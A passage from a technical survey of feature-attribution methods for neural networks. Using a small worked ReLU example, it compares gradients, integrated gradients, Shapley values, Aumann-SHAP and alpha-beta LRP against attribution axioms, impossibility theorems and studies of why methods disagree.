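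Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a design fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features and so could not distinguish these atoms.

### Moving between the two values

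*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) makes the subdivision of inputs adjustable. It explains the change from a baseline to a counterfactual, an altered input with a different outcome, such as a refused loan application modified so that the model would accept it. The method first separates the effect of changing each input alone from the extra effect, positive or negative, of changing them together. It then divides each input's change into m steps and shares out the joint effect using the Shapley value of a game whose players are the steps.

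In the example with baseline (0, 0), the coalition outputs give a joint effect of 6 − 12 − 0 = −6:

| Steps per input | Shares of the −6 (x1, x2) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −3 | (9, −3) |
| 2 | −2.33, −3.67 | (9.67, −3.67) |
| 4 | −1.89, −4.11 | (10.11, −4.11) |
| limit | −1, −5 | (11, −5) |

Taking one step per input gives the Shapley value, and as the steps get smaller, the result approaches integrated gradients. Belahcen and Mussard prove this limit for smooth functions. It also holds in this example, because the straight line meets gate boundaries only at single points.

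The calculation can group all coalitions with the same number of steps from each input. With three inputs and ten steps each, this reduces over a billion coalitions to 1,331 grid points. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of interacting inputs, so for a change involving 109 pixels Belahcen and Mussard sampled random orders instead. They suggest starting with 5 steps for regression models, 8 for neural networks and 10 for boosted trees, and adding steps until the shares settle.

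Their experiments show when the subdivision matters, but not which end of the scale is correct. On the function x1·x2² + x3, the shares of the joint effect converge to ⅓ and ⅔, which they call the ground truth. But these are the Aumann–Shapley values, so the test confirms the convergence without showing that an equal split is wrong.

On credit data, subdividing changed the ranking of inputs in 17 of 138 cases. For one pair of heart patients, it changed cholesterol's share of a joint effect from 0.0034 to −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive share a medically risky error, but the whole joint effect was only 0.0103. The model was also a set of boosted trees, to which their limit theorem doesn't apply. Another test turned an image of a 1 into a 7 by changing the highest-ranked pixels first. The classifier's probability for 7 reached 50% after four changes with subdivision and five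 without, and reached 90% after six changes in both versions.

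## Checking completeness, conservation and the other axioms

At (2, 2), where the output is 6, gradient times input assigns the two inputs (10, −6), and αβ-LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 assigns them (18, −18). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns (11, −5) and Shapley values assign (9, −3). Nobody knows the correct attribution, but we can check whether each method has the properties its users expect.

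### A procedure for checking an explanation

1. Record the output at the input, the output at the baseline, and the settings of the method.
2. For completeness, add up the scores of the inputs. The sum should equal the difference between the two outputs.
3. For conservation, add up the relevance in every layer, including what the biases and the stabiliser absorb. If the total changes, the fault lies in the layer where it changes.
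4. For the dummy property, attach an extra input whose effects cancel inside the network. It should receive zero.
5. For symmetry, take a function that stays the same when two inputs trade places, and give both inputs the same value and baseline. Their scores should be equal.
6. For linearity, explain two networks separately and then explain the network that adds their outputs. The scores should add up too.
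7. For implementation invariance, rewrite the network without changing its function, confirm that the outputs agree on many inputs, and explain it again.

One failed check shows that a method lacks a property, but passing checks can't prove that it has the property. Sarpong and Commey call the completeness check trivial for methods that are complete by construction, though it can still reveal software errors. A baseline that differs from the input in only one coordinate gives a stricter test. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 2) to 6 at the input (2, 2), so a complete method that gives nothing to unchanged coordinates must give 6 to x1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give it 6, while the gradient times the change in x1 gives 10.

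It is hard to find inputs with a known role in a large trained network. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) uses the network itself to generate features that make the output behave in a particular way, then tests whether a method treats those features the way an axiom requires.

The four methods compare as follows:

| Property | Gradient times input | αβ-LRP | Integrated gradients | Shapley values, fixed baseline |
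|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | only without biases, for a zero baseline | no | yes | yes |
| Conservation | yes, counting biases | yes, counting biases and exits, if ε > 0 | yes, through conductance | no scores inside the network |
| Dummy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Implementation invariance | yes | no | yes | yes |

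The results for the two gradient methods assume that gradients exist wherever the methods use them. The gradient is zero for an unused input and equal for two interchangeable inputs with the same value, and the gradient of a sum of functions is the sum of their gradients. Integrated gradients therefore has all three properties. Acharya and de Raaij prove completeness for Shapley values with a telescoping sum. In any order of joining, each player's contribution is the coalition's worth after that player joins minus its worth before. The intermediate worths cancel, so the contributions add up to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. Shapley values average these contributions over all orders, so they have the same sum.

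### Three counterexamples for αβ-LRP

To test the dummy property, we give the example network a third input, x3 = 2, and two neurons that each compute ReLU(x3). Their output weights are +1 and −1, so x3 never affects the output. At f, the total support rises from 8 to 10 and the total opposition from 2 to 4. The two neurons receive 2·(2/10)·6 = 2.4 and −(2/4)·6 = −3, which don't cancel. Neither has an opposing input, so with ε = 0 each passes on twice what it received, and x3 receives −1.2 instead of 0. An input is guaranteed to receive zero only if no route connects it to the output.

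For symmetry, let a, c and d all compute ReLU(x1), let b compute ReLU(x2), and let the output be ReLU(a + b + c − d). Since c and d cancel, the function treats x1 and x2 alike, and at (2, 2) they should receive equal relevance. The output there is 4. With α = 1 and β = 0, a, b and c each receive a third of the relevance, which gives x1 2.67 and x2 1.33. With α = 2 and β = 1, x1 receives 1.33 and x2 receives 2.67, so the first setting favors x1 and the second favors x2.

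Linearity fails when a skip connection adds x2 to the example's output. The attributions are (18, −18) for the example network alone and (0, 2) for the added x2, so linearity requires (18, −16) for their sum. The Routing Game instead gives each summand half of the total output of 8, so the original network starts with 4 rather than 6. The resulting attributions are (12, −8), with 4 left for the bias.

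Sarpong and Commey's table of axioms lists layer-wise relevance propagation as both complete and linear. This is right for the basic rule in a network without biases, where the rule equals gradient times input, but not for the αβ rule.

### Why conservation does not guarantee completeness

Sarpong and Commey also argue that layer-wise conservation implies completeness, because a total that never changes must arrive intact at the inputs. The argument assumes that all the relevance reaches an input. In the example it doesn't:

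| | Middle layer (h1, h2) | Inputs (x1, x2) | Bias of h2 | Sum over inputs | Sum with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8, −2 | 10, −6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| αβ-LRP (α = 2, β = 1) | 12, −6 | 18, −18 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both methods conserve the output of 6 from layer to layer, but neither gives the inputs a total of 6. αβ-LRP assigns the whole output to the bias and a total of zero to the inputs, although only x1 and x2 vary between predictions.

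Reporting the bias as a separate entry solves the accounting problem. FullGrad, a gradient method that Sarpong and Commey describe, adds the bias contributions to the gradient times the input, so its total equals the output. Completeness instead requires the total to equal the change in output from the baseline. If we add a constant of 1 to the example's output, FullGrad's total becomes 7, but the output still changes by 6 between (0, 0) and (2, 2).

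We could also split the bias's share of 6 equally between the inputs, which changes (18, −18) to (21, −15) and gives the right sum. But nothing in the network justifies an equal split, so the new attribution is no better founded than the old one, even though it passes the test.

Removing the biases makes the attributions sum to the output for gradient times input, but not for αβ-LRP. Without the bias of h2, the output at (2, 2) is 4, but the αβ rule gives (12, −12), which still sums to 0. The neuron h2 now has no negative contributions, so it passes on −8, twice its relevance of −4, and this lowers the sum from 4 to 0.

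The stabiliser accounts for the missing amount. With any positive ε, the opposing stream of h2 contains one option, the exit, which receives −1·(−4) = 4. Counting the exit brings the total back to 4. The exit therefore makes conservation exact for every neuron, even one with no opposition, but the relevance it absorbs reaches no input. In the original example with ε = 0.5, the inputs total 3.3, the bias receives 3.8 and the exits absorb −1.1, for a total of 6.

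A residual (or skip) connection can break conservation if the software passes the full relevance to both summands. Each such connection doubles the total, so ten in a row would multiply it by 1,024. Any split whose shares add up to 1 conserves the total. In the example with the added x2, an equal split gives (12, −8) and a proportional split gives (18, −16), with the rest of the 8 going to the bias in each case. Both splits satisfy conservation, so it can't be used to choose between them.

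Conductance extends integrated gradients to neurons by integrating the output's slope with respect to a neuron over that neuron's change. On the line from (0, 0), h1 rises by 4 and the output's slope with respect to h1 is 2, so h1 receives 8. h2 rises by 2 with a slope of −1, so it receives −2. The inputs receive 11 and −5. Both layers total 6, so completeness and conservation agree in this case.

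### Continuity as a further test

An explanation should arguably change little when the input changes little. At (1.5, 0.5), where the gate of h2 switches and the output is 8, the methods differ in this respect:

| Method | Gate just open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (7.5, −1.5) | (9, −1) |
| αβ-LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | (20, −20) | (32, −16) |
| αβ-LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
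| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (9, −1) | (9, −1) |

With α = 1 and β = 0, relevance is continuous in general, because a neuron that is about to close contributes almost nothing to the next layer and so receives almost no relevance. This setting also conserves relevance without exits, and it is complete for a zero baseline if no bias is positive and ε is zero. Gradient times input has neither advantage, but unlike this rule it is implementation invariant, meaning that it depends only on the function the network computes.

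### One function, two networks

We can add two copies of h1 to the example network, with output weights +1 and −1. The copies always have equal outputs, so their contributions cancel and the function is unchanged. At (2, 2) they contribute 4 and −4, which raises the total support at f from 8 to 12 and the total opposition from 2 to 6. The neuron h2 now supplies only a third of the opposition, so its relevance changes from −6 to −2. The relevance of h1 was 12, but the combined relevance of h1 and its copies is 8 + 4 − 4 = 8.

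| At (2, 2) | Original network | With two copies of h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| αβ-LRP for x1, x2 and the bias | 18, −18, 6 | 14, −10, 2 |
| Max's and Min's measures at x1 | 6, 1 | 9, 4 |
| Max's and Min's measures at x2 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Gradient | (5, −3) | (5, −3) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (11, −5) | (11, −5) |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | (9, −3) | (9, −3) |

The Shapley values can't change because they depend only on outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the invariance of gradients to the chain rule, which gives the same derivative whether or not we pass through an intermediate quantity. They say layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT fail because both use slopes between two separate points, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general. Such slopes multiply correctly along a single chain of one-variable functions, but may not when routes split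 and rejoin, as they do here. The αβ rule adds to the problem by dividing support and opposition by separate totals.

Redundant neurons can even reverse the sign of an input's relevance. If we copy h2 instead, with output weights of +16 and −16, the αβ relevance becomes 8.4 for x1 and +1.2 for x2, although raising x2 still lowers the output at a rate of 3. Redundant neurons also change the relevance when α = 1 and β = 0. Copies of h2 weighted +1 and −1 then move it from (6, 0) to (5.4, 0.6).

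Batch normalisation has an effect similar to adding cancelling neurons, which few people do on purpose. It rescales and shifts each neuron's weighted input by amounts that are fixed once the network is trained. Suppose one layer computes 3·x1 − x2 + 6 and a normalisation step then subtracts the 6. The neuron h1 is unchanged, but applying the αβ rule to the two steps separately gives (18, −30) instead of (18, −18). *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) therefore merges normalisation into the neighbouring layers before applying relevance propagation.

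Restructuring a network in this way is called canonization. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) extends it to several common architectures, and describes it as straightforward for simple ones such as VGG but challenging for highly interconnected ones such as DenseNet. A canonical form could also merge neurons with identical incoming weights, which would undo the copies of h1. But no fast procedure can recognise every pair of equivalent networks unless P = NP, because such a procedure could decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. On yes-or-no inputs, a network that evaluates the formula is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no input makes the formula true.

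### A defect or a description of the computation?

Sundararajan and colleagues consider the dependence on implementation a defect because the attributions may reflect unimportant aspects of a model. Their argument is persuasive when an explanation concerns a decision. If two networks treat every loan applicant identically, it is hard to justify telling an applicant that income counted for 18 under one and 14 under the other. A developer could also add redundant neurons to make an input look harmless without changing any decision.

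On the opposite reading, the two networks compute the output differently. Switching off the copy with the negative weight raises the output from 6 to 10, and no neuron in the original network has that effect. Someone who wants to prune, repair or steer a network needs to know about such differences. *Playing the Network Backward* takes this view when it studies the distribution of trajectories rather than the map of input scores.

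The second reading is a stronger defence of the occupation measures than of αβ-LRP. Max's and Min's measures at x1 both rise by 3, the weight of the routes we added in each direction. The change in x2's relevance from −18 to −10 has no comparable meaning, because it results from how αβ-LRP normalises each stream.

Implementation invariance applies only to networks that compute the same function. *Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of electrocardiogram classifiers trained from different random seeds, despite their high accuracy. The paper cites the axiom, but models that score equally well can still compute different functions, so even an invariant method may correctly give them different attributions.

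### What complete and linear methods cannot tell us

Integrated gradients and fixed-baseline Shapley values pass nearly every test here, but this does not mean they reliably predict what a model would do if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that a complete and linear method may be no better than guessing for this purpose.

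Their theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on one input near its current value, for instance whether it rises or falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states:

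specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1. The result has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linearity here means only that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends on its own function.
- The baseline, which may be one point or a distribution, has some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
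- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the respect the user cares about but have the same attribution. For example, suppose the models have one input with value 2, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 1.5 to 2.5. Inside the neighbourhood, model A outputs x and model B outputs 4 − x, so A rises, B falls, and both output 2 at the input. Between the baseline and 1.5, each model follows a straight line from an output of 2 at the baseline to its value at 1.5. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 2 − 2 = 0 for both models. We could obtain any other attribution by changing both models' output at the baseline.

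Linearity extends the construction to many inputs, because we can add functions of the other inputs without changing this attribution. Both models have the same attribution, so a user who relies on it to reject the first description with probability r must do so with the same probability for each model. Specificity is then at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r.

The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods cannot. The gradient can do this because it isn't complete, so behaviour at a distant baseline can't affect it. In the earlier example network with baseline (0, 4), integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave x2 positive credit, although the output falls as x2 rises.

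The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also mislead for simple, randomly drawn models. They take models of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, draw a from a normal distribution, and use a baseline with mean zero for which the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. The sign of the attribution then gives the wrong direction for the output at least a quarter of the time.

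They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time within 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions indicated the direction or strength of the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was harsh because it varied single pixels, and few users draw conclusions from one pixel.

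Their alternative is to query the model directly. If there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, an effect of a given size must span a minimum range of inputs, so enough random queries will find it. In their example, detecting whether a 5% change in ten watermark pixels can shift the output by 1% takes about 20,000 runs for over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together.

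### How far the impossibility results reach

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that a method can answer questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but completeness and linearity are compatible, and integrated gradients has both. The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values with conditional sampling, which Bilodeau and colleagues left to future work, or αβ-LRP, which is neither complete nor linear. However, αβ-LRP can also mislead about direction, as the positive relevance of x2 in the network with copies of h2 shows.

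*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) reaches a related conclusion. It proves that, for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, every attribution method that is faithful in the paper's qualitative sense is qualitatively equivalent to the gradient.

Agreement between methods that share axioms is also weak evidence. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that the existing axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two such methods may agree because they share assumptions rather than because the model's behavior determines the attributions.

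*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here, "complete" means that the ranking leaves no pair undecided, which is different from the completeness axiom. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and one model outputs 2·x1 while another outputs 2·x2. The models make identical predictions on every example, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for one and x2 first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. The argument takes four lines, and the proof is formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. One way to avoid the conflict is to combine the attributions of many models and accept ties.

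Even a faithful attribution can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from another input. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values from (0, 0) give 4 to x1 and −1 to x2. Both methods satisfy their axioms and describe the model correctly, but x2 on its own carries no information about the signal, so a doctor who took it for a marker of disease because of its attribution would be wrong.

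## Finding out why methods disagree on the same prediction

For the example network at (2, 2), where the output is 6, the methods give six different answers:

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | −3 | – | change in output per unit of each input |
| Gradient times input | 10 | −6 | 4 | those rates multiplied by the input values |
| αβ-LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | relevance through supporting contributions only |
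| αβ-LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | −18 | 0 | relevance through supporting and opposing contributions |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 11 | −5 | 6 | shares of the change in output when both inputs move together |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 9 | −3 | 6 | shares of the change when inputs join one at a time |

All of these results are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow, which perturbations count as local, and which quantity to pass back through the network. In the example, the differences also depend on the bias and on how the network is built.

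### Tracing a difference to its cause

To find the cause of a difference, we can change one choice at a time and recalculate:

| Cause | What we change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Question | multiply each rate by the input's value | (5, −3) becomes (10, −6) |
| Bias | remove the bias of h2 | gradient times input and integrated gradients both give (10, −6) |
| Path | move inputs one at a time instead of together | (11, −5) becomes (9, −3) |
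| Baseline | use (0, 4) instead of (0, 0) | Shapley values change from (9, −3) to (3, 3) |
| Opposing evidence | change α and β from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0 | (18, −18) becomes (6, 0) |
| Implementation | add two cancelling copies of h1 | (18, −18) becomes (14, −10) |

Two causes of disagreement can partly cancel. Gradient times input attributes 10 to x1 and the Shapley value attributes 9, a difference of only 1. Dividing the bias between the inputs raises x1's attribution from 10 to 11, and changing the path then lowers it to 9.

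How much of a disagreement we attribute to each cause can also depend on the order in which we make the changes. Suppose x1 receives 11 from integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) but 3 from Shapley values with baseline (0, 4). If we change the path first, x1's attribution falls from 11 to 9, and changing the baseline then lowers it to 3, so the path accounts for 2 of the difference. If we change the baseline first, the attribution falls from 11 to 3.75, and changing the path then lowers it to 3, so the path accounts for only 0.75. The same problem arises when we divide an output among its inputs, because the effect of changing one input can depend on which others we have already changed.

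### Checking the answers by intervention

People often read attributions as predictions. If x2 has an attribution of −5, they expect the output to rise by 5 without it. We can test this reading by setting inputs to 0:

| Change in output | Remove x1 | Remove x2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | −6 | +6 | −6 |
| Gradient times input | −10 | +6 | −4 |
| αβ-LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
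| αβ-LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | −18 | +18 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −11 | +5 | −6 |
| Shapley values | −9 | +3 | −6 |

No pair of numbers could pass all three tests, because removing each input separately requires attributions of 6 and −6, which sum to 0, while removing both requires a sum of 6.

αβ-LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 passes two tests, more than any other method here, yet its 0 for x2 hides both the rise from 6 to 12 without x2 and the fall at a rate of 3 when x2 increases slightly. Counting passed tests is therefore a poor way to choose a method. The test has to match the question.

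### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable, and instead looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which signs.

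Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Suppose one method gives four inputs the scores (5, −3, 2, 0.5) and another gives them (4, 2.5, 3, 1). We rank the inputs by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and compare the top three:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top three that both methods include | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
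| Rank agreement | share that both include in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for all four inputs | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs that both put in the same order | 5/6 |

Only the second and third inputs change places, so the squared differences in rank sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·15) = 0.8. The same two explanations can look nearly identical or mostly different, depending on the measure. All six measures ignore the size of the scores once the inputs are ranked. In the example network, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values from (0, 0) agree perfectly on every measure.

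Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their data included news sentences, photographs, and records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each (the COMPAS dataset) and 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. The models ranged from logistic regression and tree ensembles to neural networks for text and images.

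For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news sentences, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the results depended on whether the methods scored image segments or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

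Disagreement tended to be stronger for datasets with more features, and it was at least roughly as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Longer lists of features can make exact matches less likely even if the explanations are no worse.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. For the linear function 5·x1 + x2 at (1, 10), the gradient is (5, 1) and ranks x1 first, while gradient times input is (5, 10) and ranks x2 first. Both are correct, and anyone who knows the input can convert one into the other.

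In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of their responses, they said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time when asked which explanation they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because it favours explanations that hide a model's unexpected behaviour.

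Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) described resolving them with arbitrary rules of thumb or having no way to resolve them.

### Disagreement within one method

The same method can also give different explanations of one prediction, depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies how the choice of perturbation changes explanations of models that detect floods in radar images. It treats strong disagreement as a warning that a single explanation needs further checks, but points out that explanations can agree and all be wrong. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values with baseline (0, 4) both give x2 positive credit, which would mislead someone who took it to mean that raising x2 raises the output.

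Attributions can also disagree because they come from different types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with identical predictive behaviour across 24 datasets. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type but differed substantially between types, such as tree-based and linear models. The differing attributions may still be correct, since models that agree on a dataset can compute different functions. The paper proposes a score that predicts which explanations will be stable across model types, which would help someone draw conclusions about the data rather than about one model.

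### Attempts to reduce disagreement

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to two sources: how methods treat interactions between inputs, and how they treat statistical dependence between them. They distinguish three ways of handling interactions. A pure effect measures what an input does alone, a full effect measures what it adds when all the others are present, and a partial effect is the Shapley value. In the example with baseline (0, 0):

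| Effect | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 12 | 0 |
| Partial | 9 | −3 |
| Full | 6 | −6 |

The three rows differ only in how they treat the joint effect of −6. Pure effects leave it out, partial effects give each input half, and full effects give each input all of it. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed way of removing inputs, such differences are always weighted sums of interactions.

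They therefore divide the input space into regions where interactions or dependence are weak, and explain the model separately in each. Suppose a model contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaged over all the data, x1 alone has no effect. In the cases where x2 is 1, the effect of x1 is 3·x1 by every measure.

We can do the same in the example by moving the baseline to (1.5, 1), where the output is 6.5 and all three gates are open. Every combination of baseline and actual values now lies in the same linear region, so pure effects, full effects, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the gradient times the change in each input all give (2.5, −3). But the methods agree because we have replaced the original question, why the output is 6 rather than 0, with an easier one, why it is 6 rather than 6.5. αβ-LRP still gives (18, −18) because it doesn't use the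 baseline.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion that common explanations reveal nothing about a model beyond the prediction itself unless we already know something about the model, for instance that it is simple or robust. Restricting an explanation to a region where the network is linear gives us this kind of knowledge.

A different approach is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement about the new model is not evidence that any explanation of the old one was right. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead compares the methods using unit tests, which are small checks that programmers run on parts of a program.

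### Disagreement as approximation in different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all approximate the model by a linear function g. Each method chooses g to minimise an average error:

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

The random perturbation ξ defines the neighbourhood of the input x, and ℓ is the error measure. Plain gradients add tiny amounts of noise to the input and compare slopes. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 and also compares slopes. KernelSHAP switches individual features on and off and compares outputs.

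In the example, multiplying the input (2, 2) by a number below ½ gives slopes of (12, −4) with respect to the scaling of each input, and a number above ½ gives (10, −6). Their average, (11, −5), is the single pair of slopes with the smallest squared error, and it is also the integrated gradients attribution.

This view explains the two groups that Krishna and colleagues found. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad add noise to the input, while gradient times input and integrated gradients scale it. On a linear model, the first group recovers the weights, and the second recovers the weights multiplied by the inputs.

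Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as that of the best linear approximation over the whole input space, meaning the one whose largest error is smallest. For example, 5·x1 − 3·x2 + 2 matches the network exactly around (2, 2), but at (0, 2) it gives −4 and the network gives 0. A neighbourhood that includes both points needs a different approximation.

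αβ-LRP falls outside this account because it depends on how a network is built, not only on the function the network computes.

### Disagreement as different shares of interactions

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, cover more methods, including αβ-LRP. A journal published the work as *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024). It splits the change in output from a baseline b into independent effects ψ(i) and interaction effects J(S):

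f(x) − f(b) = Σᵢ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

The second sum runs over all groups S of two or more inputs. In the example, the independent effects are the pure effects of 12 and 0, and the only interaction effect is the joint effect of −6. Shapley values, integrated gradients and removing one input at a time all keep the independent effects and differ only in how they share out the −6.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful attribution should cover nearly all of the effects, give each effect only to the inputs involved in it, and distribute each effect exactly once. Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three principles. Removing one input at a time fails because it counts the −6 twice, and gradient times input fails because it ignores higher-order effects. αβ-LRP can violate the second principle: when an interaction occurs only among inputs that oppose a neuron, it can give part of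 that interaction to an input that supports the neuron.

These principles don't determine which method is best, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. Both (9, −3) and (11, −5) satisfy them. The theory also relies on Taylor series, which the ReLU networks discussed here lack, so Deng and colleagues approximate them with Softplus networks. Their result for αβ-LRP covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't explain the final (18, −18).

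An explanation can also score interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs. *A Unifying Framework to the Analysis of Interaction Methods using Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) analyses attributions together with methods that score groups of inputs. In the example, the scores could be 12 for x1, 0 for x2 and −6 for the pair, which correctly predict all three removals. As the number of inputs grows, however, there are soon too many possible groups for a person to read through their scores.

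### What the games add

The games explain differences between methods that arise inside the network. They show how the gradient combines support and opposition, and how α, β and the stabiliser affect relevance at every neuron. Neither of the other accounts follows an output through all the layers in this way.

*Playing the Network Backward* also uses the games to compare calculations directly, instead of comparing lists of scores. If two calculations follow a trajectory ζ with probabilities p(ζ) and q(ζ), the Hellinger distance between them is:

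H = √(1 − Σ √(p(ζ)·q(ζ)))

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common. In the Stopping Game for the example network, the inputs (2, 2) and (1, 0) share the two trajectories through h1, which have probabilities 1/2 and 1/6 for both inputs. The sum is 2/3, so the distance is √(1/3), or about 0.58, even though the output is 6 for both inputs.

The distance between the two versions of αβ-LRP is 0, because α and β don't affect how likely each trajectory is. The attributions (6, 0) and (18, −18) come from the same distribution of play, so their disagreement must come from another part of the game. A distance of 0 therefore does not guarantee similar attributions.

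| Account | Main source of disagreement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | different neighbourhoods and error measures | αβ-LRP and the network's interior |
| Taylor interactions | different shares of joint effects | plain gradients and routes through several layers |
| Backward games | different policies and trajectory weights | the choice of baseline and the worth of coalitions |

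The games have no baseline, so by themselves they cannot explain why changing the baseline can change a Shapley value's sign. The other two accounts can, because the baseline determines the neighbourhood in one and the sizes of the effects in the other.

### Choosing by question

| Question about the prediction at (2, 2) | Method | Answer for x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| What would a small change in an input do? | gradient | 5 and −3 per unit |
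| What would happen if one input were 0? | run the network again | output falls by 6, or rises by 6 |
| How do we divide the change from (0, 0) between inputs that are either present or absent? | Shapley values | 9 and −3 |
| How do we divide it between inputs that can vary by degrees? | integrated gradients | 11 and −5 |
| How strongly do open routes support and oppose the output? | occupation measures in the Stopping Game | 6 for and 1 against, 0 for and 3 against |
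| How does relevance spread through this particular network? | αβ-LRP, with α and β stated | 18 and −18, or 6 and 0 |

The type of data narrows the choice further. Han and colleagues recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication for continuous inputs, and LIME, KernelSHAP or removal for inputs that are either on or off. Switching a continuous input on and off can miss its effect entirely. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so changing x from 1 to 0 leaves the output the same, although the slope at x = 1 is −π. Han and colleagues find none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several discrete values, such as categories.

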